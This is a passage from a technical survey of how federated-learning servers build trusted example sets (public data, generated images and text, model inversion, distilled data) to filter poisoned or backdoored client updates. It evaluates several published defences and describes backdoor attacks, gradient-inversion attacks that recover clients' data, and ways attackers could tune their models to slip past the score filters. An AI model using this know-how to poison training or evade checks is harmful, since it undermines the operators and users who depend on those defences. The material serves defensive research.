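For clients, this is the most private source so far, because no example leaves a phone. However, it raises privacy concerns for people outside the system. Someone who posted a photograph or joined a medical study years ago may not have expected a company to use the data to check strangers' phones. Using a few hundred examples instead of millions affects fewer people but doesn't protect those whose data is still used. These concerns are much greater for faces, voices and medical records than for drawings of circles.

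Attackers can also get public data, so a malicious client that knows which examples the server uses can imitate g₀, just as it could with a set copied to clients. Keeping the choice of examples secret helps, especially if the operator picks a few hundred from a very large collection. Data the provider never published is harder for attackers to guess.

For some tasks, there may be no existing data that closely matches the clients' data. People rarely publish their private conversations. The public recordings of phone movements that Cao and colleagues used came from 30 people, who can't represent everyone who walks with a stick, pushes a wheelchair or carries the phone in a handbag. In a language with few speakers, most of the available text may be official documents or religious translations. The operator can still use such data to catch broken or wildly wrong updates, but it would need data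 from people in the missing groups before using the set to decide how much weight each client gets.

### Signs of a poor proxy

With a poor proxy, honest clients from the same groups usually receive low scores round after round. A low score alone is weak evidence of a poor proxy, because honest clients in the sketch experiment averaged only about 0.4. The operator should therefore compare scores between groups, for example by language, region or phone model.

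Suppose 20% of clients write in Finnish and average 0.1, while the others average 0.4. If all updates have the same length after rescaling, FLTrust gives the Finnish clients

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4)

or about 6% of the total weight, less than a third of their share of the population. The model then learns little from them. On-device tests may show its accuracy in Finnish standing still while other languages improve, even though the overall average looks healthy.

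Low scores could also mean that someone is attacking through Finnish phones. A few hundred accounts created in the same week would support that suspicion, while thousands of long-standing users across the country would suggest that the problem is in the trusted set. The operator can check by paying annotators for a small number of Finnish examples, adding them to the set and scoring new rounds with both versions. If most Finnish clients score higher with the new version, the old set was causing the low scores.

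The server can do this monitoring without keeping a record of anyone's individual score. It can add each score to a running total for the client's group, delete the score, and release only averages over many phones, with noise added if necessary. Very small groups remain a problem because their averages are either too noisy to be useful or too revealing to publish. These are also the groups that public data is most likely to miss.

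## Generating examples with a pretrained model

An operator that lacks examples of some kind of client data can generate them with a pretrained model. For example, it can prompt an image generator for pictures of bicycles or a language model for messages in Finnish. If the prompts are based only on class names, clients don't have to share anything. But the generated examples follow patterns in the model's training data, which may not match the clients' data.

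### Images made from class names

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026), in *SD-CSFL*, filter updates with generated images. They make the set before federated training starts:

1. They ask ChatGPT-3.5 for attributes that suit the task. For birds, these include species, feather colours, poses and surroundings.
2. They combine randomly chosen attributes into prompts, such as one for a green parrot on a branch in a forest.
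3. Stable Diffusion v2, a public text-to-image model, draws the pictures. Each picture's label is the class its prompt asked for.

The paper describes the pictures as deliberately artistic, with bold brushstrokes meant to make a damaged model's uncertainty easier to detect. However, its appendix describes them as photorealistic.

In each round, the server runs every client's model on the pictures and calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the model's behaviour is. The score is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the predictions are less certain. Sageflow, the defence by Park and colleagues, calculates the same measure on public data and rejects models above a fixed limit. SD-CSFL instead rejects the clients with the highest and lowest scores and keeps those between the δ/2 and 1 − δ/2 quantiles, where δ is a number the operator chooses.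 With δ = 0.6, it keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The server recalculates the cut-offs in every round because the entropy of honest clients' predictions falls as training proceeds.

Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients training on CIFAR-10 or on Birds-525, a set of photographs of 525 bird species. The server had 14,523 generated pictures for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for the birds, or 39 per species. Attackers made up 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients and used five published attacks. IPM and ALiE damage the model generally. IPM pushes updates in a harmful direction, while ALiE keeps each parameter of its updates within the range of honest ones. A3FL, F3BA and CerP plant backdoors.

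Alharbi and colleagues report up to 35% higher detection of general attacks and an 80% reduction in backdoor success compared with the other defences they tested, which did not include FLTrust. Protection was weaker when the clients' data differed more. In that setting, the A3FL attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 0.2 when 20% of clients were attackers, but rose as high as 0.4 with 40% and about 0.6 with 60%.

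These experiments give little evidence about how many pictures a server needs or how good they must be, because Alharbi and colleagues did not vary the number of pictures or compare artistic pictures with realistic ones. In the closest test, they replaced the generated pictures with real CIFAR-10 images that no client held, and the real images did slightly better. Drawing equal numbers from each class raised accuracy and reduced successful backdoors when client data was non-IID, but made no noticeable difference when every client had similar data.

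The paper reports that the generated pictures differ greatly from the real images, with an average cosine similarity near zero, and uses this to argue that the pictures are private. Their privacy doesn't depend on that result, because Stable Diffusion never saw the clients' data in this experiment. The low similarity is better evidence that the pictures are a poor match for the real images. Entropy scoring apparently tolerates this mismatch, but a server that used the same pictures to compute FLTrust's g₀ might give honest clients low scores.

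In PDGAN, an earlier defence, the server trains its own image generator. It then tests each client's model on the generated images and rejects models with low accuracy. Ying Zhao and co-authors published PDGAN in 2019, before good text-to-image models existed. Training the generator takes real auxiliary data, so the operator has to find clean data first. It also uses the clients' updates, which gives attackers a way to influence the test. With a pretrained generator such as Stable Diffusion, the server needs neither auxiliary data nor client updates to generate test images.

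### How the percentile cut treats honest clients

With 40% of clients malicious and moderately uneven data, Alharbi and colleagues report these rates on CIFAR-10:

| δ | Attackers caught | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 27% |

The published rule can't produce these figures with 30 clients, 12 of them malicious. At δ = 0.6 it rejects 18 clients. If these include all 12 attackers, the other six are honest, which is 33% of the honest clients, not 17%. At δ = 0.25 it rejects about eight clients, fewer than the nine that make up 75% of the attackers.

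The position of the attackers' scores matters too. According to the paper, backdoored models are less certain than honest ones on clean pictures, so their scores are higher. Suppose all 12 attackers score above all 18 honest clients. At δ = 0.6, the server rejects the nine highest scores and the nine lowest, so three attackers get through and half the honest clients are rejected. The paper's claim that the share of honest clients rejected never exceeds δ can also fail under attack. If the 12 attackers occupied the middle of the ranking, the server would keep only them and reject all 18 honest clients.

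Attackers might be able to bring their models' average entropy close to the middle. Anyone can prompt Stable Diffusion with the same class names, so a malicious client could generate similar pictures and train its model until its average entropy on them matched that of the global model it had received. The five attacks in the experiments don't try this.

A rank-based cutoff also rejects the same share of clients when nobody is attacking. In a cohort of 1,000 phones with one attacker, setting δ = 0.6 would discard about 600 updates and catch at most one attacker. Alharbi and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts scores within half a standard deviation of the median. It caught 93% of attackers and rejected 6% of honest clients, which many operators would prefer. With more uneven data, it caught only 67% of attackers and rejected 18% of honest clients.

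Scoring time grows in proportion to the number of clients. The defence took 19.45 seconds per round, so if that figure is for 30 clients, 1,000 clients would take about 11 minutes on the same hardware.

### Text that phones help to select

An operator can prompt a language model for text in the same way, as Google did for Gboard. Asking repeatedly for "a text message in Finnish" is likely to produce many similar messages, so it is better to vary details such as the relationship between the writer and the recipient, the topic and the length. Five relationships, eight topics and three lengths give 120 prompts for each language. The prompts should also ask for abbreviations, typing errors and missing punctuation, because language models usually write more neatly than people do on phones.

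The operator still has to guess what clients write about. Private Evolution, a method that *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced for images, uses private votes to improve the guess. A generator can produce examples close to private data, but it rarely does so without guidance. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, adapted the method to text on phones:

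1. The server collects candidate texts from the web or from a public language model.
2. It sends each phone up to 2,048 embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the candidates' meanings.
3. The phone embeds its owner's texts and gives one vote to the nearest candidate for each of them.
4. The phone adds a little random noise to its vote counts. Secure aggregation adds up all the phones' counts, and the combined noise provides differential privacy.
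5. The server subtracts a threshold from every total and sets negative results to zero, which removes candidates whose votes are probably noise.
6. It draws candidates at random in proportion to their remaining votes, so popular ones appear several times.
7. It varies each surviving text by hiding some of its words and having another language model fill the gaps. The new texts are the candidates for the next round.

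Suppose phones cast 1,000 votes on four candidates:

| Candidate | True votes | With noise | After subtracting 100 | Share of next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "running late, see you at 7" | 520 | 497 | 397 | 55% |
| "can you get milk" | 400 | 431 | 331 | 45% |
| "The committee approved the report." | 60 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| "Quarterly revenue rose by 4%." | 20 | −12 | 0 | 0% |

After one round, the candidates look much more like text messages. But they no longer include anything like the committee sentence, even though 6% of the texts were closest to it, because the threshold that removes noise also removes uncommon kinds of writing.

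*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, explains that selection needs differential privacy because it is the step that extracts information from real data. Nothing the server does with the totals afterwards causes further privacy loss. PrE-Text makes use of this by collecting the texts selected in every round and prompting the language model LLaMA-2-7B with three at a time to write more like them.

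Hou and colleagues tested PrE-Text with 1,250 simulated clients on each of four datasets: job advertisements, forums, microblogs and technical questions. They trained a small language model on two million generated texts and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) of real client text. At ε = 1.29, accuracy on job advertisements was 71.8%, compared with 70.2% for text generated without votes, 70.3% for the better of two private federated training methods, and 73.0% for text expanded from the real data without privacy. The votes therefore closed a little over half of the gap between text generated without votes and text expanded from the real data on job advertisements, and about a third on technical questions.

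PrE-Text also took 11 rounds of communication instead of 100. However, its experiments divided each dataset among clients at random, so no client had unusual text. The results don't show how much the votes of a small group with unusual text would influence the generated examples.

### Later methods and what they were built for

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes POPri, a method that changes the generator itself. The server writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts. Each phone scores all 18,000 texts by their average similarity to its own text, and the server receives only the noisy totals. For each prompt, the server pairs the best-scoring text with the fifth-best and trains the generator to prefer the best. It uses the fifth-best rather than the worst because the generator learns little from a text that is nothing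 like client data.

The experiments used parliamentary speeches and abstracts of biology papers, all published after the generator's training data ended. The table shows next-token accuracy, at ε = 1 except in the columns for no client data and no privacy.

| Data | No client data | Private federated training | Private Evolution | POPri | Real data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology abstracts | 60.6% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
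| Speeches | 68.4% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

Raising ε to 7 made almost no difference to POPri or Private Evolution, so an operator would gain little by accepting the weaker guarantee.

Repeated voting is awkward on phones because each round must wait until enough of them are charging and online. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that contacts phones only twice. Each phone places its text's embedding in one cell of a grid, where similar texts usually share a cell. Some phones report their cell in encrypted form, and the server announces which cells received enough reports. Phones in those cells then send noisy embeddings, split between two servers that must not collude, and the servers recover only each cell's average. Another model turns each average back into text, which GPT-2 paraphrases.

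At ε = 4, the generated texts resembled 71% and 82% of the common real texts in two collections of requests to chatbots and language models, compared with 60% and 80% for a centralised version of Private Evolution. Results were less encouraging for restaurant and shop reviews. A classifier trained on the generated reviews predicted star ratings with at most 32% accuracy at ε = 4 and 45% at ε = 8. The centralised method reached 49% and 51%, real reviews 63%, and guessing 20%. The generated reviews resembled real ones but did not contain enough information about the rating for a server to judge clients that train a rating model.

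PrE-Text, POPri and the grid method all produce data for training or analysis. None of the three papers uses its generated text to score client updates, so that use is untested. Good training results are only indirect evidence that it would work. Training on two million texts averages out many odd ones, but each text in a trusted set of a few hundred has much more influence. But FLTrust needs only a rough direction, so weaker text might be good enough. An operator could test this by comparing g₀ with the average update from a large group of phones, as with public data.

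The extension would also have to deal with dishonest votes. All three designs assume that phones follow the protocol. In Private Evolution, a malicious phone can't insert its own sentence, because the server supplies every candidate, but it can promote one of the server's. In the earlier example, 100 false votes for the committee sentence would give it about 10% of the next draw. Under secure aggregation, a single phone could cast all 100 unless it had to prove that its votes were within a limit.

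### What each kind of generation reveals

Class names and general knowledge about the task reveal nothing about any client. The privacy risk starts when the operator uses client data to choose prompts or select texts, and ε then limits how much the result can reveal. At PrE-Text's ε of 1.29, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 3.6 times as likely, apart from a very small chance of failure. At its other setting, an ε of 7.58, the factor is about 1,960.

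This privacy loss adds to that of federated training if the same people take part in both. Under the simplest rule, which is to add the ε values, generation at ε = 1.29 and training at ε = 2 give a total of 3.29. Replacing the set every three months using new votes from the same people would bring the total for generation alone to 5.16 a year. The server could instead replace the set using new prompts and no votes, which would add no privacy loss.

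PrE-Text and POPri protect everything a person contributes, but Bao and colleagues assume one text per person, so someone who contributed ten would have weaker protection.

None of these guarantees covers the people whose data trained the generator. A model can memorise an example and reproduce it almost exactly, and the server would then hold a stranger's photograph or message. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that PrE-Text gives no privacy guarantee for this data and call for a proper audit of it before deployment. If there are only a few hundred examples, the operator can search the web for long word-for-word matches and for copies of images, and discard any text that contains a real name, address or phone number. A search can't find an original that was never public or is no longer online, so a model whose developer documents its training data is safer.

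### Finding wrong labels, repetition and gaps

Generated pictures can have wrong labels because the model may not produce what the prompt intended. A prompt for "crane", meaning the bird, may produce a building site, and one for a rare sparrow may produce a more common sparrow. Alharbi and colleagues don't describe any check of their labels. Their score uses labels only to balance the classes, so a few mistakes would do little harm. In FLTrust or a loss-based filter, mislabeled pictures would count against clients that had learned the right label.

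Good prompts prevent some of these mistakes. The operator should replace each class name with an unambiguous description, such as "crane, the long-legged wading bird", and ask for one object per picture. Two people should then label every example without seeing its prompt, and the operator should keep only the examples to which both gave the intended label. Telling similar species apart may take a specialist.

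For a large set, the operator may check only a sample. If 100 random examples contain no errors, the error rate of the whole set could still be about 3%, or around 600 of the 20,475 bird pictures. An automatic classifier can help find suspicious examples, but it shouldn't be the current global model. If attackers had trained that model to confuse two species, it would accept pictures of one labeled as the other.

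Repetition is harder to notice because each example may look fine on its own. In the earlier calculation for FLTrust, 100 independent examples gave g₀ a cosine of 0.71 with the true update. If the 100 examples are instead ten near-identical versions of each of ten pictures, they are equivalent to about ten independent examples, and the cosine falls to 0.30. Generating more pictures from the same prompt may not fix this.

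Varying how the generator writes helps only up to a point. Bao and colleagues scored groups of texts by how much their wording overlapped, so a lower score means more variety. Making the paraphrasing model more random lowered the score from 52.3 to 47.5 at ε = 4, but real reviews scored 27.7. POPri's output became more varied at first, then less so. It came closest to the real data in round 7 of 20, so the operator has to know when to stop.

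To check for repetition, the operator can embed the examples, find each one's nearest neighbour and remove near-duplicates. It can then compare the spread of the remaining examples with that of a small real set, such as examples from volunteers. The attributes in the prompts also need checking, because a language model asked to suggest them may put every parrot in a forest and none in a cage. The operator's own list of client groups is a better starting point for choosing attributes.

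The generator may never have learned local or specialist content, and votes can only select from what it generates. Wang, Gounley and Hanson (2026) show this in *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, using medical abstracts divided among 20 simulated organisations. They trained a classifier on the generated abstracts to recognise abstracts about healthcare. The classifier's accuracy was 53.6% with an unmodified generator, and private votes raised it only to 58.6%. Accuracy reached 73.5% when two of the organisations first fine-tuned the generator on their own abstracts and the others then voted. The privacy guarantee was ε = 8 for each record. Fine-tuning a language model is realistic for a hospital with its own servers but not for most phones.

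Deliberately protecting rare texts can also create gaps. In their main experiments, Bao and colleagues count a text as rare if fewer than 100 texts lie close to it, and they design the method to avoid producing anything similar to a rare text. A group of 100 is a tiny share of a million texts but 1% of 10,000, and an operator that wanted the set to cover such a group would have to get examples elsewhere.

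Votes can hide these gaps. Hou and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes only English when some clients write only Spanish. The Spanish speakers' phones still have to score the English candidates, and their scores may push the generator towards text that is useless to them. In Private Evolution, the operator could add a "none of these" option, which a phone would choose when even the nearest candidate was too far from its text. If 60% of votes from Finnish phones went to this option, compared with 3% from English phones, the Finnish part of the set would need work before the server used it to score Finnish clients.

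Where a pretrained model can't generate good examples, a different generator may be able to, or annotators may have to supply them. For images, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) replaces the pretrained model with a simulator, such as a computer graphics program, and selects from its output in the same way. A simulator places the objects itself, so its labels should be reliable even for scenes that a pretrained model draws badly. But it can only draw what someone has programmed it to draw, and it doesn't help with Finnish text messages.

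## Reconstructing examples from the current global model

Pretrained generators can miss what clients hold because they were trained on other people's data. The server can instead try to reconstruct examples from the global model, which was trained on the clients' data. This method, called model inversion, optimises inputs until the model gives them chosen labels. It needs no volunteers, public data or outside generator, and an operator can repeat it in every round.

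### From a label back to an input

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Inversion keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the example. The server picks a label y, starts from a random input x and repeats

x ← x − η ∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)

where f is the model, η is a step size and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.

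For example, a model with two input features and parameters w = (2, 1) might give label A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so it favours A whenever w·x is positive. At x = (0, 0) the probability is 0.5. One step with η = 1 moves x by 0.5 × (2, 1), to (1, 0.5), where w·x is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. A second step raises it to 0.95. The model now classifies x as A with high confidence, but x is just a scaled copy of the model's parameters, and nothing in the calculation made it look like a real A.

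With photographs the result tends to be a strange texture. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) notes that such "dreamed" images are easy to recognise as unnatural, and introduces a method called DeepInversion to improve them. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature using its mean and variance and store running averages of both during training. DeepInversion penalises a batch of synthetic images whose features have different statistics:

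R(x) = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μ̄ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̄²ₗ‖ )

μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the batch's means and variances in layer l, and the barred values are the stored ones. If a feature had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in training, but has a mean of 7 and a variance of 0.1 in the synthetic batch, the penalty for that feature would be 5 + 0.9 = 5.9.

DeepInversion was designed to transfer knowledge from one trained network to another without the original data, not to check untrusted clients. It relies on stored batch-normalisation statistics, which are less reliable in federated learning. If a feature averages 0 on half the clients and 10 on the other half, the stored mean may be 5, a value that neither half often produces. Most language models have no batch-normalisation layers, so they lack these statistics. Text is also hard to reconstruct by inversion because gradient descent can't change a word slightly,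 as it can a pixel's brightness.

### A generator trained against the global model

Inverting images one at a time is slow. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) train a generator that can produce as many images as the server needs. They adapt the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The server has no real images to train a discriminator on, so they replace the discriminator with the global model.

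In each round:

1. The server sends the global model to the chosen clients, who train it as usual.
2. While they train, the server puts a copy of the global model in the discriminator's place and keeps its parameters fixed.
3. The generator G takes random noise z and a requested label y, and produces an image G(z|y). The fixed model D classifies the image, and the server adjusts G to reduce the average cross-entropy, E[ℓ(D(G(z|y)), y)].
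4. The server generates q images for each of the C classes. Each image's label is the class requested.
5. When the clients return their models, the server measures each one's accuracy or loss on these qC images.
6. A filter removes the low scorers, and the server combines the rest.

The simplest filter accepts any model whose accuracy is above a fixed threshold, but the right threshold may differ between models and datasets. An adaptive filter resets the threshold in every round to the mean or median accuracy of the clients' models. A third filter groups the models into two clusters by accuracy and accepts those in the larger cluster.

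The loss in step 3 rewards only correct classification. A generator could ignore the noise, produce one image per class and still drive the loss close to zero. For a ten-class task, the server would then have only ten distinct images, no matter how large q is. It should therefore check for near-duplicates here too.

### Testing decision boundaries with unrealistic images

Zafar and colleagues rely on the images lying on known sides of the global model's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its predicted class changes. They don't expect the images to represent the clients' data. If a client's model puts many of the images on the wrong side, its boundaries have moved far from the global model's.

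The two-feature model shows what such a test can detect. A positive output means A. The generated input is (1, 0.5), and a real example of A is (0, 2).

| Model | Parameters | Output on the generated input | Output on the real input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Honest client | (2.2, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Attacker reversing the model | (−10, −5) | −12.5 | −10 |
| Subtler attacker | (3, −1) | 2.5 | −2 |

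The generated input exposes the first attacker even though it looks nothing like a real example. The subtler attacker's model gives exactly the same output as the global model on that input but gets the real example wrong, because its change lies in a direction that the generated input doesn't test. Minimising cross-entropy also pushes generated inputs away from the decision boundaries, to where the global model is very confident, so small shifts in a boundary may not change any of their labels.

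For the same reason, these images are a poor basis for FLTrust. The generator is optimized to produce images that the global model already classifies almost perfectly, so training on them hardly changes the model. The server's update, g₀, would be tiny, and FLTrust would shrink every client's update to the same length. Inverted images are better suited to scoring accuracy.

Accuracy on the reconstructed examples is biased because it measures agreement with the previous global model. A client that returned that model unchanged would get a nearly perfect score, while an honest client that had learned something new might score lower. If the server rejects updates that score below the mean, a few clients that did no training could raise the mean enough to exclude useful updates.

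### How well the Uppsala defence worked

Zafar and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. They trained for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Between 10% and 30% of clients were malicious. These clients sent random noise, reversed their models and multiplied them by five, trained on rotated labels and scaled up the result, or planted a backdoor triggered by a few short lines in the corner of an image.

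The data had two levels of unevenness in how the classes were spread, set by a number α. The paper calls α = 1 IID, but the classes are still noticeably uneven at that setting. If α = 1 sets each client's mix of ten classes, a client's largest class makes up 29% of its data on average, compared with about 10% under an even spread.

The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and 30% malicious clients. The last column is the backdoor's success rate.

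| Method | Random noise | Rotated labels | Reversed models | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Geometric median | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Generated images, fixed threshold | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Generated images, clusters | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Generated images, median threshold | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Generated images, "Mixed-1" | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
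| Generated images, "Mixed-2" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Plain averaging reaches 0.88 without an attack, so most of the filters nearly cancel the effect of the three attacks meant to cause general damage. Mixed-1 and Mixed-2 are adaptive filters, but the paper doesn't define either name where it describes its filters.

The median threshold does badly because attackers sometimes form a majority. When the server picks 10 clients at random from 100, of which 30 are malicious, it gets at least six malicious ones about 4% of the time, or about eight rounds out of 200. The median threshold keeps the upper half of the scores, so it can then let attackers through. One bad round also affects later ones, because the server trains its next generator against the damaged model.

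On the easier MNIST data, reversed models defeated most of the filters. With α = 1 and 30% malicious clients, the fixed threshold kept accuracy at 0.99, but accuracy fell to 0.11 with clustering and to between 0.10 and 0.53 with the adaptive filters. The paper's discussion gives 0.99 for the adaptive filters in this test, which contradicts its table. The paper doesn't explain why digits gave worse results than photographs.

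The results were even worse for backdoors. On CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and 20% malicious clients, the median filter caught 4% of the backdoored models and rejected 55% of the honest ones, which is worse than rejecting clients at random. The backdoored models must have scored higher on the generated images than most honest models. The attackers had first trained them on images with the trigger, then retrained them on a mixture that included ordinary images, which restored their normal accuracy.

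A more reliable starting model helped, because a global model that has had little training produces images that are almost useless for testing. With 10% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate under the median and clustered filters was 0.20 when the attack began after 100 clean rounds, compared with 0.60 when it began after only 5 or 10. Zafar and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a pretrained model, a few trusted clients or a robust combining rule. An operator who has a pretrained model or trusted clients may already have a source of trusted examples.

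The filters also discard honest updates. The median filter keeps the best half of the updates, so with one malicious client in ten, it should reject that client and four of the nine honest ones, or 44%. On MNIST with 10% malicious clients, it rejected 43% of honest updates. Without an attack, it would reject half. Discarding honest updates lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only one or two percentage points, because the clients' data was similar enough for half of them to represent the rest.

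That might not hold if each client had only a few classes. A client with two classes could return a model that has partly forgotten the other eight and so scores badly on a balanced set of images. The more uneven of the two settings, α = 0.5, doesn't test this well, because most clients probably still had several classes. Without attackers, every filter reached 0.88 or 0.89 on Fashion-MNIST at both settings, while plain averaging reached 0.89.

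The experiments don't show whether generated images work as well as real ones, because they compare the filters with plain averaging, medians, trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, none of which uses data on the server. The attacks also weren't designed to fool the filter, although every client receives the global model and could train a similar generator against that model to keep its own score high.

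Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may limit the method at large scale. The generator trains at the same time as the clients, so it delays the round only if it takes longer than they do. Scoring then runs every generated image through each client's model. With 1,000 clients and 1,000 images, that is a million classifications per round, which a data centre can manage if the model is small enough to run on a phone.

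### Inverting each client's update

The global model mixes everyone's data, so its inversions can't show what any one client trained on. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *FedInv*, invert the clients' updates instead. They build on Deep Leakage from Gradients, an attack on federated learning that searches for inputs x′ and labels y′ whose gradient matches the gradient g that a client shared:

min ‖∇ᵥᵥ ℓ(x′, y′; w) − g‖²

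where ∇ᵥᵥ is the gradient with respect to the parameters w. This resembles dataset distillation, which optimises a small dataset so that training on it has the same effect as the real data. If g comes from a single small batch, the result can be very close to the client's actual examples.

FedInv deliberately matches updates less exactly. Each client trains for several passes, so the server receives only the sum of many steps. In the MNIST experiments, each of the 20 clients made ten passes over about 3,000 images in batches of 100, or about 300 steps. The server divides the client's total change by the number of steps and matches that average. It assigns random labels and optimises only the inputs. Because updates shrink as training converges, the server keeps differences between clients visible by multiplying the average by a factor that changes between rounds.

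The result is a dummy dataset for each client. The server compares these using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. For each client, it keeps the larger cluster of distances and adds them up. The paper's diagram gives an example with four clients:

| Client | Distances to the other three | Distances kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
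| 1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.8 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.8, 2.7 | 2.8, 2.7 | 5.5 |

The server then clusters the scores, keeps the larger group and rejects client 4. It has no trusted set in the usual sense, because every dummy dataset comes from a client it is checking. FedInv therefore needs an honest majority, and the operator has to supply an upper limit on the number of attackers.

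Zhao and colleagues tested it for 20 rounds on digit, clothing and phone-sensor datasets, usually with 40% malicious clients and very uneven data. The attacks included backdoors. They report that it significantly outperformed earlier defences against attacks designed to resemble honest updates. The tests used few clients, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 190 with 20 clients to 499,500 with 1,000. For MNIST, each pair requires 7,840 distances, one for each of 784 pixels in each of ten classes, so 1,000 clients would need about 3.9 billion distances per round, as well as 1,000 separate inversions.

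The privacy problem is more serious because each dummy dataset belongs to a known client, whereas images from the global model reflect many clients at once. Zhao and colleagues call their inversion "privacy-respecting", but their changes limit only what FedInv itself recovers, not what the operator could recover by running a stronger attack on the same update. FedInv also requires each client to report its batch size and number of passes, which would help such an attack. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) treats this kind of inversion as a threat to defend against. It tests three inversion attacks, including Deep Leakage from Gradients, on client models with and without its protection, and measures how closely the recovered images match the originals.

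Secure aggregation rules FedInv out, because it leaves the server no separate updates to invert.

### Realism and privacy pull against each other

Inverting the global model can turn information buried in millions of parameters into pictures that anyone with access can look at. In a face recogniser with one class per person, a realistic image of a class is a picture of that person. Inversion gives the server no new information, because the server already has the model, as does every client.

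Zafar and colleagues say their method preserves privacy because it needs no outside data. They don't measure how much the generated images reveal, and they don't train with differential privacy. The images may well be too unnatural to expose anyone, but that depends on the model and the generator. Other attackers have recovered much more. *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (2023) reports that a malicious client, rather than the server, extracted training inputs in every scenario tested, including under robust combining rules.

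Differential privacy gives a firmer answer, through a property called post-processing. Suppose a training procedure M satisfies differential privacy with strength ε, and the server applies some function h to the resulting model without looking at the clients' data again. Here h includes training the generator and producing images. For any set T of possible images, let S be the set of models from which h produces something in T. Then

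Pr[h(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[h(M(D′)) ∈ T]

The images therefore have the same guarantee as the model. If h uses random noise, as a generator does, the argument holds for each value of the noise and so for their average. An operator that already trains with differential privacy, as Google does for Gboard's language models, could generate a new set of images in every round without further privacy loss. The guarantee doesn't get stronger, so images from a model with ε = 10 have only the model's weak protection.

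Post-processing covers the images but not the filter, which has to examine the clients' raw updates. Suppose nine clients score 0.90 and a tenth scores 0.95. The mean is 0.905, so a mean threshold accepts only the tenth. If the tenth client's data changes and it scores 0.10 instead, the mean falls to 0.82 and the filter accepts the other nine. One client's data can therefore change whether every other client's update is accepted, and noise designed to hide a single clipped update is not enough to hide that. A fixed threshold avoids the problem because whether a client is accepted depends only on its own update and the global model. As with FLTrust, the server would also have to divide by a fixed number.

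Under differential privacy, realism and privacy still conflict, but more for rare data than for common data. If thousands of clients photograph bicycles, a model can learn what bicycles look like without depending much on any one person, so realistic bicycle images reconstructed from it needn't expose anybody. If only three clients photograph a particular kind of wheelchair, a faithful image of it would have to depend heavily on those three people. A strong privacy guarantee prevents the model from learning much about that wheelchair, so inversion can't recover a faithful image. Without the guarantee, the server might get a realistic example, but it could show something in one of those three people's homes.

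## Building examples from the training history or from clients' generators

Model inversion uses only the latest global model. A server that also keeps earlier versions has a record of how training changed the model, and it can look for examples that would have changed it in the same way. Clients can also train generators on their own data and send them to the server, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Neither approach needs volunteers or public data, but both build the trusted set from contributions that the server has hardly checked.

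### Distilling examples from stored models

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, apply dataset distillation to a series of stored global models in a defence called SafeFL. The server does the following:

1. It saves the global model from each of the first 25 or 30 rounds.
2. It starts with 100 artificial examples, made up of inputs X and labels Y.
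3. It picks a saved model wₐ at random and trains a copy on these examples for 15 steps, which gives a model ŵ.
4. It compares ŵ with wₐ₊₁₅, the model saved 15 rounds after wₐ, and changes X and Y slightly to bring the two closer.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 between 5,000 and 10,000 times, then uses the finished set for the rest of training.

The objective is

min over X, Y of ‖ŵ − wₐ₊₁₅‖², where ŵ is the result of training wₐ on (X, Y) for 15 steps.

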